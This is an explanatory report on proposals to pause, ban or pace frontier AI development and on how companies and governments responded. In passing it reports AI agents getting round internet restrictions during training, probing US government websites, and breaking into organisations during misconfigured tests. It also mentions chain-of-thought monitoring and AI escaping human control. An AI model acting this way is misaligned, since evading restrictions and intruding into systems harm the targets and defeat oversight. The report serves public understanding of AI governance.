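OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for "extreme caution" and voluntary slowdowns in September, in an essay called "An Alien Mind". On 22 November, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a way to decide when to slow down. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text, with lower scores for better predictions. OpenAI publishes its logarithm:

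log-perplexity = average of −ln(p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The company scored its models on a fixed sample of its own code kept out of their training. The middle column below converts the scores into typical probabilities (geometric means), assuming natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What OpenAI observed or expects |
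|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Over 45% | Major new abilities in hacking and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further new abilities, of an unknown kind |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor their models better. One milestone might be a replacement for today's chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning. He hopes for a series of such limits, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. He considers this urgent because he expects that AI could discover an "avalanche" of better pretraining methods as soon as 2027, faster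 than researchers improve their oversight.

He did not say where the first limit should be, and gave the range from 0.68 to 0.70 only as the point where he expects new abilities to appear. Reuters noted that he had not specified the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

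Perplexity has one clear advantage over the compute thresholds in earlier proposals because the score falls when better algorithms produce a stronger model with the same compute. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a METR employee writing as Tenobrus in a personal capacity considered it "directionally much better" than compute alone for this reason.

But perplexity doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining. As thezvi observed, OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a far more capable model released almost three years later. Nearly all the progress came from later stages of training and from reasoning. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed GPT-5.2. Pachocki acknowledged this weakness, which is why he wants other measurements too.

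Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* also noted that companies' scores are hard to compare because companies split text into tokens differently and train on different data. An inspector could score every model on the same secret text and average the errors over characters instead of tokens, but a model trained on more text of that kind would still do better. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no sign that any other developer had agreed to the idea.

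Altman and Greg Brockman adopted it in their essay for OpenAI on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's. They proposed limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control, according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*, and it asked its rivals to make the same commitment.

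The requirement to demonstrate safeguards resembles the safety condition in FLI's 2025 Statement. But Altman and Brockman expect to build superintelligence under limits, whereas FLI would forbid it until scientists and the public agreed. Altman and Brockman also gave no number, date or enforcement body. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, read OpenAI's essay as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

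### Wang and Zuckerberg

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that "superintelligence is arriving". Days earlier, an Anthropic mathematician had claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with help from Claude. Common Dreams reported that the claim was still unverified. Wang argued that AI could soon automate AI research, because it takes much less intellect than such a proof. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", as quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He wanted the industry to leave its "default path", but did not say what it should do instead.

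Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with most of the post but pointed out that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that governments should require it to. Fithian proposed immediately stopping the training of new frontier models and negotiating an international deal with China.

Wang's boss, Mark Zuckerberg, had already disagreed with Amodei and Altman. In September he implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and cited Meta's delay of its Muse model as evidence of the company's caution, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. According to a post by Wang, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), Zuckerberg's alternative was for every lab to spend "the vast majority" of its compute on serving customers rather than on recursive self-improvement. This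 would slow self-improvement only if it reduced the compute spent on it. A company that doubled its data centres could keep the same proportions and still spend twice as much compute on self-improvement.

### What the companies stopped

OpenAI's halts mostly followed incidents or bad test results. In August it paused one kind of training for two weeks, which Axios linked to the Hugging Face attack (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). The Press Trust of India attributed the wider halt in September to an agent that got round internet restrictions during training on 20 September, while the Associated Press attributed it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Anthropic described its own summer pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A month earlier it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during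 misconfigured tests.

| Company | What it stopped or delayed | How long | Trigger or stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release of Mythos | February to June | It considered the model too dangerous for the public |
| Anthropic | External hacking tests and some riskier training | Several weeks in summer | Security and alignment work |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement-learning training for models it planned to release | Two weeks in August; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | The Hugging Face break-in |
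| OpenAI | Other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools | From September, until it was confident of additional safeguards | Agents that evaded restrictions or probed government sites |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Dropped the planned October release | Poor results in internal safety tests |
| Meta | Release of Muse | Months | Safety and security concerns |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | No incident; a higher safety standard |
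| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model in capabilities research | 14 days after training | An experiment |

Every training halt of known length was far shorter than the six months FLI had requested in 2023. The longest delay with known dates, for Mythos, affected only its release. Sales also continued, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay and two more models on 9 November. But the companies had made no comparable halts in response to FLI's letter, and OpenAI said its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

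### Whether the steps were too small

The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the 14-day wait so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the second essay, he changed the 50 to 85. He calculated that if people lose control of AI after six more generations of Claude, the waits will have delayed that loss by 6 × 14 = 84 days.

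He thought a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do. Activists and bloggers called this position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Scott Alexander argued against it in November, and Vitalik Buterin, whose gift had created FLI's endowment, argued for it. In *Stop!* (2026), Geoff Ralston, a former head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, asked individual researchers to quit frontier work. He thought specialised models, such as those that predict protein shapes, could bring many of the benefits.

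Amodei answers this with a theory he calls the "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a safer practice and rivals copy it to attract staff and customers. He tells recruits to inform the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. The method works best for the leading company, so a developer that stopped alone would lose much of its influence. But he concedes that leading also speeds up the whole field, and that the method still works to some extent for a company that is behind.

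thezvi, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, seized on those concessions. If a safety-minded company can pull others upwards from second place, it has less reason to race for the lead. He also complained that Amodei asserts that companies can build AI safely without arguing for it, and promises to stop if that proves wrong without explaining how he would find out.

Mowshowitz supported much of the proposed law but doubted that it would constrain companies, because a company could write a risk report to satisfy the regulator and keep its real analysis elsewhere. He said Anthropic had already written one framework to comply with California's SB 53 and another for its own use. He praised the promise to admit evaluators, but reported that the companies were not giving them full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets. That is a serious gap in Amodei's plan, which relies on evaluators to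 notice what a company might otherwise hide.

### The share listing

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November after raising $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. Amodei's second essay came out eleven days later. The blogger at techtrenches.dev pointed out that nobody outside the company had seen the original pretraining date or would see the new one, and that Anthropic alone would decide when the work was good enough to resume. Amodei also had not said that anyone would check which research jobs used a new model during its 14-day wait.

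Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its share prospectus on 26 October, which listed among the risks to investors that the company had put off pretraining "for more than a month". The blogger thought some delay had probably occurred, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The disclosure is decent evidence that the delay was real, though not of its exact dates.

The evidence on timing is weaker. Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* three days after filing confidentially for its listing, and the blogger found other warnings close to product launches or fundraising. But Anthropic released models so often in 2026 that almost any essay would have appeared near a launch. The November essay also came too late to raise the price of the shares the company sold.

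Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but investors had known of the delay for a month, and index funds had to buy the stock that day because MSCI was adding it to its global indexes. The rise is therefore weak evidence that investors saw the announcement as good publicity, or of Amodei's motives or the cost of the delay. Defenders of Anthropic had better evidence that the company was giving something up. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

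### Whether the rules would favour Anthropic

In June, the blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) called a pause "pretty convenient" for a company that would keep earning billions in revenue while its competitors stopped developing. In 2023, critics had accused Elon Musk of trying to hold back a leader. Anthropic was now one of the leaders, so it was suspected instead of wanting to keep others from catching up.

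Amodei's law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. That spares small firms, but a newcomer approaching the frontier would have to cover the expense of testing, evaluators and months of waiting with much less money than Anthropic has. The waiting period would still burden the leader most, because it applies to models significantly more capable than existing ones, and followers could use the time to catch up. Amodei also opposes using federal law to override stricter state laws in most areas, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with the rules.

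A draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress is better evidence for the charge. Politico reported on it in October, and the 37-page text leaked days later. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could ask a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt. It would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. After criticism, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise the part on state laws.

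That draft was far weaker than the law Amodei described six weeks later. He may have changed his mind, or Anthropic may have asked Congress for what it thought could pass. Amodei has not yet offered legal text for the speed limit, so Anthropic's next draft will be better evidence of its position than either essay.

### Whether slowing down would help rivals

Amodei himself makes the main argument against a complete stop, which is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He estimated that American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of each other and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A single six-week delay uses up a noticeable part of an American company's lead over its American rivals, but little of its lead over Chinese companies.

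Amodei's proposed law could use up much more of the US lead over China. Repeating Häggström's calculation with waits of 60 to 90 days gives a total delay of 12 to 18 months over six generations of models, which is longer than the whole lead Amodei claims. Both calculations exaggerate the delay, because researchers could keep working with older models during each wait. Still, if Chinese companies did not wait too, the United States would probably lose some of its lead. Amodei is relying on export controls and an agreement with Beijing to make up for that.

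Mowshowitz thought that the American lead was larger than Amodei believed, and that Washington had other ways to restrain China. Ralston saw little point in winning a race that ends in disaster. Mowshowitz also wanted Amodei to say plainly whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if everyone, including China, agreed to it, and suspected that he would still oppose it.

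## How the demand changed from a six-month pause to a prohibition

In 2023 FLI asked for six months without larger training runs. By 2025 it was asking for a ban on superintelligence with no end date, and in 2026 Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. These demands are hard to rank by severity because they would stop different things.

| Proposal | What it would stop | Threshold | How long | Condition for lifting | Who must act | How anyone would check |
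|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI's letter, March 2023 | Training | "More powerful than GPT-4" | At least six months | None; the term runs out | All AI labs, or failing them governments | "Verifiable", but no method given |
| PauseAI's proposal, October 2024 | Training | 10^12 parameters, 10^25 operations, or likely to outperform GPT-4 | No end date | Developers can build such systems safely and under democratic control | UN members, by treaty | Chip tracking, energy monitoring, inspections |
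| FLI's Statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Outperforms all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks" | No end date | Broad scientific consensus and strong public buy-in | Nobody by name | Not specified |
| MIRI's draft treaty, November 2025 | Training, some research, undeclared chip clusters | 10^24 operations; permission needed from 10^22 | No end date | Agreement of the Executive Council | States, led by the US and China | Resident inspectors, chip registers, intelligence services |
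| Data centre bill, March 2026 | Building and upgrading AI data centres | AI "at scale", or over 20 megawatts with dense racks or liquid cooling | No end date | New laws on safety review, jobs and local consent | Congress and data centre owners | Inspections and subpoenas |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Superintelligence; training of advanced AI; AI that develops new AI | Ban: exceeds humans in most domains, or can disempower humanity. Pause: 10^25 operations | Ban permanent; pause has no end date | Ban: repeal. Pause: a working department with rules | US developers, under a new department | Inspections; approval before development and release |
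| Amodei's proposed law, November 2026 | Use of a new model to build the next; models that outrun their safeguards | "Significantly more capable"; other thresholds not set | 60 to 90 days, extendable | Time passes; for a blocked model, safety catches up | Frontier companies, under US law | Audits, licensed testers, resident evaluators |

The House version of the Sanders-Casar bill, H.R. 10538, sets a training-compute threshold that was missing from the sponsors' summary. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that the bill generally defines an advanced system as one trained with at least 10^25 operations, and that the head of the new department would adjust the figure every year. According to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* in Tom's Guide, the department could also order companies to disconnect dangerous systems from the internet, modify them or make them inoperative.

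Critics' objections changed as the demands came to be directed at governments rather than companies. In 2023 Andrew Ng doubted that anyone could enforce a pause without the state. In 2026 Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control the kill switch, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

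### Grok-3 as a test case

Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, is a useful example because it far exceeds every compute limit in the table but is well short of superintelligence. Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 4.6 × 10^26 operations, compared with about 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4. The example assumes that each proposal was in force when xAI was planning the run.

FLI's staff suggested compute as a stand-in for "more powerful". On that measure Grok-3 was far over the 2023 limit:

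(4.6 × 10^26) ÷ (2 × 10^25) = 23

Both figures are outside estimates, but even if GPT-4 took twice as much compute as Epoch thinks, Grok-3 would still have taken more than 11 times as much as GPT-4. The dates matter more, because a six-month pause that began in March 2023 would have ended about 17 months before Grok-3 came out. FLI's letter would have stopped Grok-3 only if the labs had stayed paused until they could prove their systems safe.

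PauseAI's proposal and the House bill set the same compute threshold, and Grok-3 is at 46 times that level. GPT-4 is at about twice the threshold, so the bill's pause would begin at a lower level than the one FLI requested three and a half years earlier, when models were much weaker. During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one they had not yet released. If Grok-3 had already been on sale, customers could presumably have kept using it. But developers also use fine-tuning to correct a model's faults, so on a literal reading xAI could not have repaired it without the department's help.

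Under MIRI's draft treaty, Grok-3's training compute would have been 460 times the upper limit, and xAI would have had to declare its chips and admit inspectors long before it reached that point.

The data centre bill would have worked differently, because everything depends on when it passed. xAI trained Grok-3 at Colossus, which it built in 2024. With 100,000 chips the site would need roughly 150 megawatts, more than seven times the bill's power limit, so a moratorium that year would have prevented its construction. Once Colossus existed, the bill would have left the training alone. At the chip speed that MIRI assumes, the whole run takes about 53 days:

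(4.6 × 10^26) ÷ (10^20 operations per second) = 4.6 million seconds

FLI's 2025 Statement covered only superintelligence, so it would not have applied to Grok-3, which plainly did not outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The permanent ban in the House bill would probably not have applied to Grok-3 either, for much the same reason, but the bill's pause would have.

Amodei's speed limit would have allowed xAI to train and sell Grok-3. At most, xAI would have had to wait 60 to 90 days before using Grok-3 to help build its successor, and only if Grok-3 counted as significantly more capable than earlier models. Grok 4 came out about five months later, so xAI could have waited the full 90 days and still had time to use Grok-3 on it. Regulators might still have blocked Grok-3 under Amodei's capability thresholds, which he prefers to a cap on compute. But he gives no values for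 them, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* points out, so nobody can say whether Grok-3 would have passed.

Grok-3 did not threaten human survival. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence alone can argue that their rule would have allowed this harmless product, while the compute limits would have blocked it needlessly. Supporters of the limits can reply that xAI could not be sure of this before it trained the model. A compute limit is crude, but an inspector can apply it before training.

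### The reasons for asking for a ban

FLI does not appear to have published a full explanation of why it moved from a pause to a prohibition. Its complaint from 2023 is that the companies ignored its call for a pause, as every major laboratory did. But a company that refuses to stop for six months has no obvious reason to stop for good, so the refusal is a reason to ask governments instead. FLI at first asked them for less than a ban. In September 2023 it called for registration, audits and licences, and it published the Statement only two years later. The letter's failure therefore explains why FLI turned to governments better than it explains why it asked for a ban.

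MIRI's staff object to a fixed-term pause because it could end before anyone knows how to make superintelligence safe. Yudkowsky made this argument in 2023, when he guessed that the work might take 30 years. The record so far supports his view that it would take longer than six months. In 2025 scientists at the Shanghai dialogue reported that AI systems could already undermine their creators' control, and in late 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist was still looking for better ways to monitor models.

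A fixed term can still make sense if a limited amount of extra time would do a lot of good. Amodei wrote in his September essay that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. A short pause is also easier to agree to than an endless one, and would have shown whether the companies could coordinate. ControlAI, which now campaigns for a prohibition, chose a fixed term of 20 years in its 2024 plan.

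Miotti, the head of ControlAI, has made the fullest case against merely slowing down. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, published in September 2026, he argued that a slower path to superintelligence "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". He had given his premise in June, in Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*: no technical solution was in sight, and research on controlling AI was falling further behind AI's abilities. He took little comfort from arms control, because even nuclear weapons are tools that people decide to use, whereas a superintelligence would pursue its own objectives.

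On that premise, delay only postpones the disaster. Amodei has the opposite premise. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he has to believe that companies can make the risk acceptable through "operational excellence" and moderate caution. Neither Miotti nor Amodei has shown that he is right. Miotti's "nothing" is too strong in any case, since researchers might find a solution during the delay even though they haven't found one yet.

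Miotti also says that a ban on superintelligence would not affect other AI. ControlAI has given congressional offices of both parties a draft bill that would prohibit superintelligence while allowing AI development for defence and economic competition to continue. This addresses a weakness of the 2023 letter, whose proposed pause would have covered any sufficiently large language model, whatever its purpose.

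But the claim fails once someone tries to enforce the ban. MIRI's treaty forbids superintelligence in its first article and, to enforce this, also forbids even training runs hundreds of times smaller than Grok-3's. ControlAI's 2024 plan would ban AI systems that can improve other AI systems. By 2026, that might have included the coding models that every large developer used daily. Claude, for example, was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged.

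Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, makes the same point with an example from biology. An AI that can design a deadly virus might also design a vaccine against it, so banning the AI could deprive people of the vaccine. This is a fair objection to the Sanders-Casar bill, which would also forbid systems able to help design biological weapons, but not to the 2025 Statement, which would allow a specialised system for designing vaccines. Vaccine research and weapons research use many of the same skills, so the bill's effect would depend on how the new department distinguished between them.

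The call for a prohibition drew broader support than the call for a pause. FLI's Statement won more signatures than its 2023 letter, and the Center for AI Safety called the Statement's signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. Miotti points to the same breadth and adds that Vice President J.D. Vance told AI companies "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". Vance's remark was conditional, though, so a company could deny that the description applied to it and continue its work.

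The demand for a prohibition does not clearly have more public support than the demand for a pause. In FLI's own 2025 poll, 64% supported an immediate pause, and 64% opposed building superhuman AI under current conditions. Many more people had heard of the dangers by 2025, so a second letter asking for a pause might also have attracted more signatories than the first. The change probably helped most with conservatives and clergy who like technology but do not want a machine above humanity. It has helped less with legislators. According to Miotti, the British bill that Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September 2026 had cross-party support, but no Republican member of Congress appears to have backed the American bill.

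### What the prohibition left vague

The 2023 letter specified a date, a duration, a named model and an addressee. The Center for AI Safety, which welcomed the Statement, drew a similar contrast, saying that the letter had called for "a specific policy on a clear time frame" while the Statement showed a consensus and called for action. In September 2023, a reporter could check whether the labs had paused, and they had not. Nobody can check a company's compliance with the Statement that way, because FLI did not say what developers should immediately do differently.

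Some critics think no drafting could fix this. *AI as Normal Technology*, a paper that treats AI as a tool like electricity or the internet, calls superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". It predicts that AI will change the economy over decades and that people can stay in control without drastic measures. It also argues that severe restrictions would make matters worse by adding to the inequality that new technologies often bring. The forecast may be wrong, but the objection to the concept is harder to dismiss, because the sponsors of the American bill changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks.

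The 2023 letter was less exact than it looks beside the Statement, because it gave no measure of "more powerful". Its limit, fixed at GPT-4, also went out of date. By late 2026 it would have covered almost every model a business might want to buy, including some that anyone could download. A limit defined by ability does not have this problem.

MIRI and the House bill brought back numerical limits, even though these would also stop a great many ordinary models. A rule that inspectors can apply before training therefore covers far more than superintelligence, while one limited to superintelligence gives them nothing to measure. This vagueness isn't unique to prohibitions. Amodei's thresholds also give inspectors nothing to measure, since he has left the values to an agency.

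### Pause, ban and pacing side by side

Calls for a prohibition never replaced calls for a pause. Yudkowsky demanded an indefinite worldwide halt a week after the date on FLI's letter, and PauseAI's marchers were still asking for a moratorium on training in November 2026. Many people did not distinguish between the demands. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a British peer, backed the 2025 Statement in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, an article for Transformer in February 2026. He wrote of a "prohibition", of a "moratorium", and of work that should be "paused" until scientists agreed that it was safe, and he meant the same thing each time.

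In the July letter on pacing, more than 1,300 staff of American AI companies asked the government to support work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development (quoted by Noahpinion). They were asking for the means to slow down later, so someone could sign without wanting to slow down yet. Amodei went further in September and November, but he still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic delayed its next training run and, according to Freedom Bunker, held back new frontier releases until it got better at detecting misuse. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

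FLI has not treated pacing as a rival demand. In September 2026 Aguirre described calls for it as "welcome", though he thought the urgency required more practical measures.

Sanders and Casar put a ban and a pause into one bill, with different thresholds for each, and the two would end differently. When he presented the bill, Sanders told the Associated Press that it "doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down'", the Los Angeles Times reported. In his press release the same day, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, he compared the AI race to driving toward a cliff, where slowing slightly is not enough and "you hit the brakes". Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original sponsors, later wanted Democrats to pause advanced AI, regulate the industry and ban superintelligence on the first day of the next Congress.

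## What effect the calls had on law, government and company conduct

Governments and companies took many steps on AI after March 2023, and campaigners have claimed some of the credit. Most of these claims rest on the fact that an official acted after a call came out. That is weak evidence, because ChatGPT, GPT-4 and later a run of security incidents were also pushing officials in the same direction.

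Four kinds of evidence are better: an official text cites the call, an official says that it prompted action, a law adopts part of what the campaigners wanted, or developers stop, which was the aim of most of the calls. One kind doesn't imply the next, because a legislator can cite a letter while rejecting its main demand, and a company can stop for its own reasons.

### The European Parliament and the AI Act

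The best-documented official response to FLI's 2023 letter came within a month, when twelve members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act, including its two lead negotiators, Dragoş Tudorache and Brando Benifei, published *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023). They "took note" of the letter, shared some of its concerns and disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements". They also agreed with its "core message", which they took to be that powerful AI needed significant political attention, although the letter's main demand was that labs stop training.

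They promised rules for foundation models (large general models that developers adapt to many uses) and asked Joe Biden and the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, to convene a summit. They wanted companies to be more open with regulators and to keep control of what they were building. They did not ask any laboratory to pause. The closest they came to calling for a slowdown was inviting other countries to "exercise restraint and responsibility".

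Tudorache thought the letter's call for a pause was "unnecessarily alarmist" but treated it as "another signal we need to focus serious political attention on the issue", Fox News reported. This is direct testimony about the letter's effect from the person with perhaps the most influence over Parliament's text, although "another" suggests he had already had several such signals. Some coverage overstated the connection. European Interest reported that the group supported the six-month halt, but the group's own letter does not.

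The final AI Act contains rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Regulators can also designate a model below that threshold, on their own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, as lawmakers explained in the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025). Epoch estimates that training GPT-4 took about twice the threshold, so the EU's threshold is not far from FLI's. But a developer that crosses the EU's threshold does not have to stop, although it must test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

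The letter may deserve some credit for these rules. The people who promised them in April 2023 had just read it and mentioned it by name, and Parliament adopted a version of the rules that June. But the Act had already been in draft for nearly two years when they made that promise, as The Next Web pointed out, and the member states' governments had agreed in December 2022 on a text that covered general-purpose AI. ChatGPT had since shown legislators in Brussels what such a system could do.

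The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also lobbied on the Act directly, which was more likely to influence it than an open letter. Late in 2023, France, Germany and Italy pressed for self-regulation of foundation models, with developers publishing "model cards" that describe their own systems. FLI argued in *Protect the EU AI Act* that such cards were already common and could not replace thorough testing by independent experts. The negotiators kept binding duties in the Act. The letter probably made the subject more urgent, but the EU would very likely have written rules for these models without it.

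### Washington and Bletchley Park in 2023

In the United States, the letter came up at a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023. Gary Marcus, who had signed it, testified beside Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who repeated that his company was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, objected to a moratorium because the rest of the world would not wait. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified before the same subcommittee in July. The letter may have helped its signatories get invited to testify, but Congress also invited Altman, whose company they wanted to stop, and passed no law.

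The British government held the summit that the members of the European Parliament had asked other leaders to convene. It took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The United States, China, the EU and more than 20 other countries signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but they did not agree to halt anything. In a speech the week before, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction, which had not asked anyone to stop developing AI, and said that Britain would not rush to regulate.

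Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October, two days before the summit. It required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. The threshold was about five times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, so it was aimed at future models. The order partly matched FLI's April brief, which had urged governments to monitor large runs. But Biden did not cite the letter, and companies that filed their reports could train any model they chose. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told reporters that watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as the villain had given Biden plenty more to worry about.

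Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after it was issued. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, uses the same threshold and applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The largest of them must publish their safety plans, and all must report serious incidents to the state. New York has a similar law that takes effect in January 2027. Neither state requires a developer to delay a training run. FLI asked for this kind of regulation in 2023, but so many others had asked for it by 2025 that it can't be traced to one letter.

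### Britain and the United Nations in 2026

The British campaign had more time to take effect. ControlAI's supporters had secured debates in the House of Lords, and Alex Sobel had introduced his bill to prohibit superintelligence, but the government's September 2026 update on AI listed no bill on frontier models. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law the same month.

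On 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, went further than any British leader before him, telling a committee of MPs that the prospect of AI building better AI without people "has come a lot closer in recent months" and that the world was at a tipping point (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). He wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI at their November 2027 summit, under Britain's presidency.

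Burnham did not ask for a pause. He proposed four guardrails, set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in;
- developers disclose the risks they know about and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

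A developer could meet all four while training larger models every year. If self-improving AI is as close as Burnham fears, a compact that countries sign a year later may also come too late to affect it.

Burnham's office attributed his change of mind to conversations with the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, and with the heads of AI laboratories. He had spoken to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis two days earlier. The institute published its briefing letter at his request. In it, the institute described "significant limitations" in current safety methods and found no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A cyberattack had also just crippled the ministry that pays benefits, and Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools.

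The prime minister's office did not mention FLI, ControlAI or the more than 120 lawmakers who back ControlAI's statement. Those lawmakers may have made it politically safer for a prime minister to talk about losing control of AI, but nobody in government has said so. There is much stronger evidence for Amodei's influence than for the campaigners', because the prime minister sought him out and asked what governments should do.

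Amodei had also taken his case to the United Nations Security Council, where he and Altman spoke on 23 September, the day Bernie Sanders unveiled his bill. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that technology executives urged the UN to act that day. The Council can bind every member state, but the United States can veto any of its resolutions, and Trump had told the General Assembly on 22 September that he rejected global control of AI.

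### Trump's order and the White House accord

Trump refused to slow AI down, but his administration moved towards overseeing it. In early June 2026 he signed an order that lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before their release, if the developers agree (Newsday (2026)). An earlier draft allowed 90 days. PPC Land (2026) reported that Trump delayed signing it after objections from industry and David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and that the final version cut the period to 30 days.

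PPC Land considered the logic identical to that of the safety review Trump had abolished 17 months earlier, because both let officials see powerful models before the public did. Two administrations with opposite views of regulation had adopted much the same policy, which suggests that the models' capabilities mattered more than any particular letter. The public could not easily judge how the reviews worked. In September a coalition was still asking the administration to publish its framework, in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

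On 29 September the White House announced an accord with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Vice President J.D. Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The companies promised internal controls to track what their models can do, teams to run those controls, outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams.

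Trump called the accord morally binding, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech report. It has no legal force. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quoted Semafor's description of it as "nonbinding". On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) listed:

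| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for checking that models don't enter computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance |

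The promise about computer systems is plainly a response to the summer's break-ins. The promise of auditors resembles both a demand in FLI's 2023 letter and the proposal for outside evaluators that Amodei published 17 days before the accord. No official has said which of these influenced the accord. The accord does not limit training, and a company that missed a deadline would face no penalty beyond possible embarrassment.

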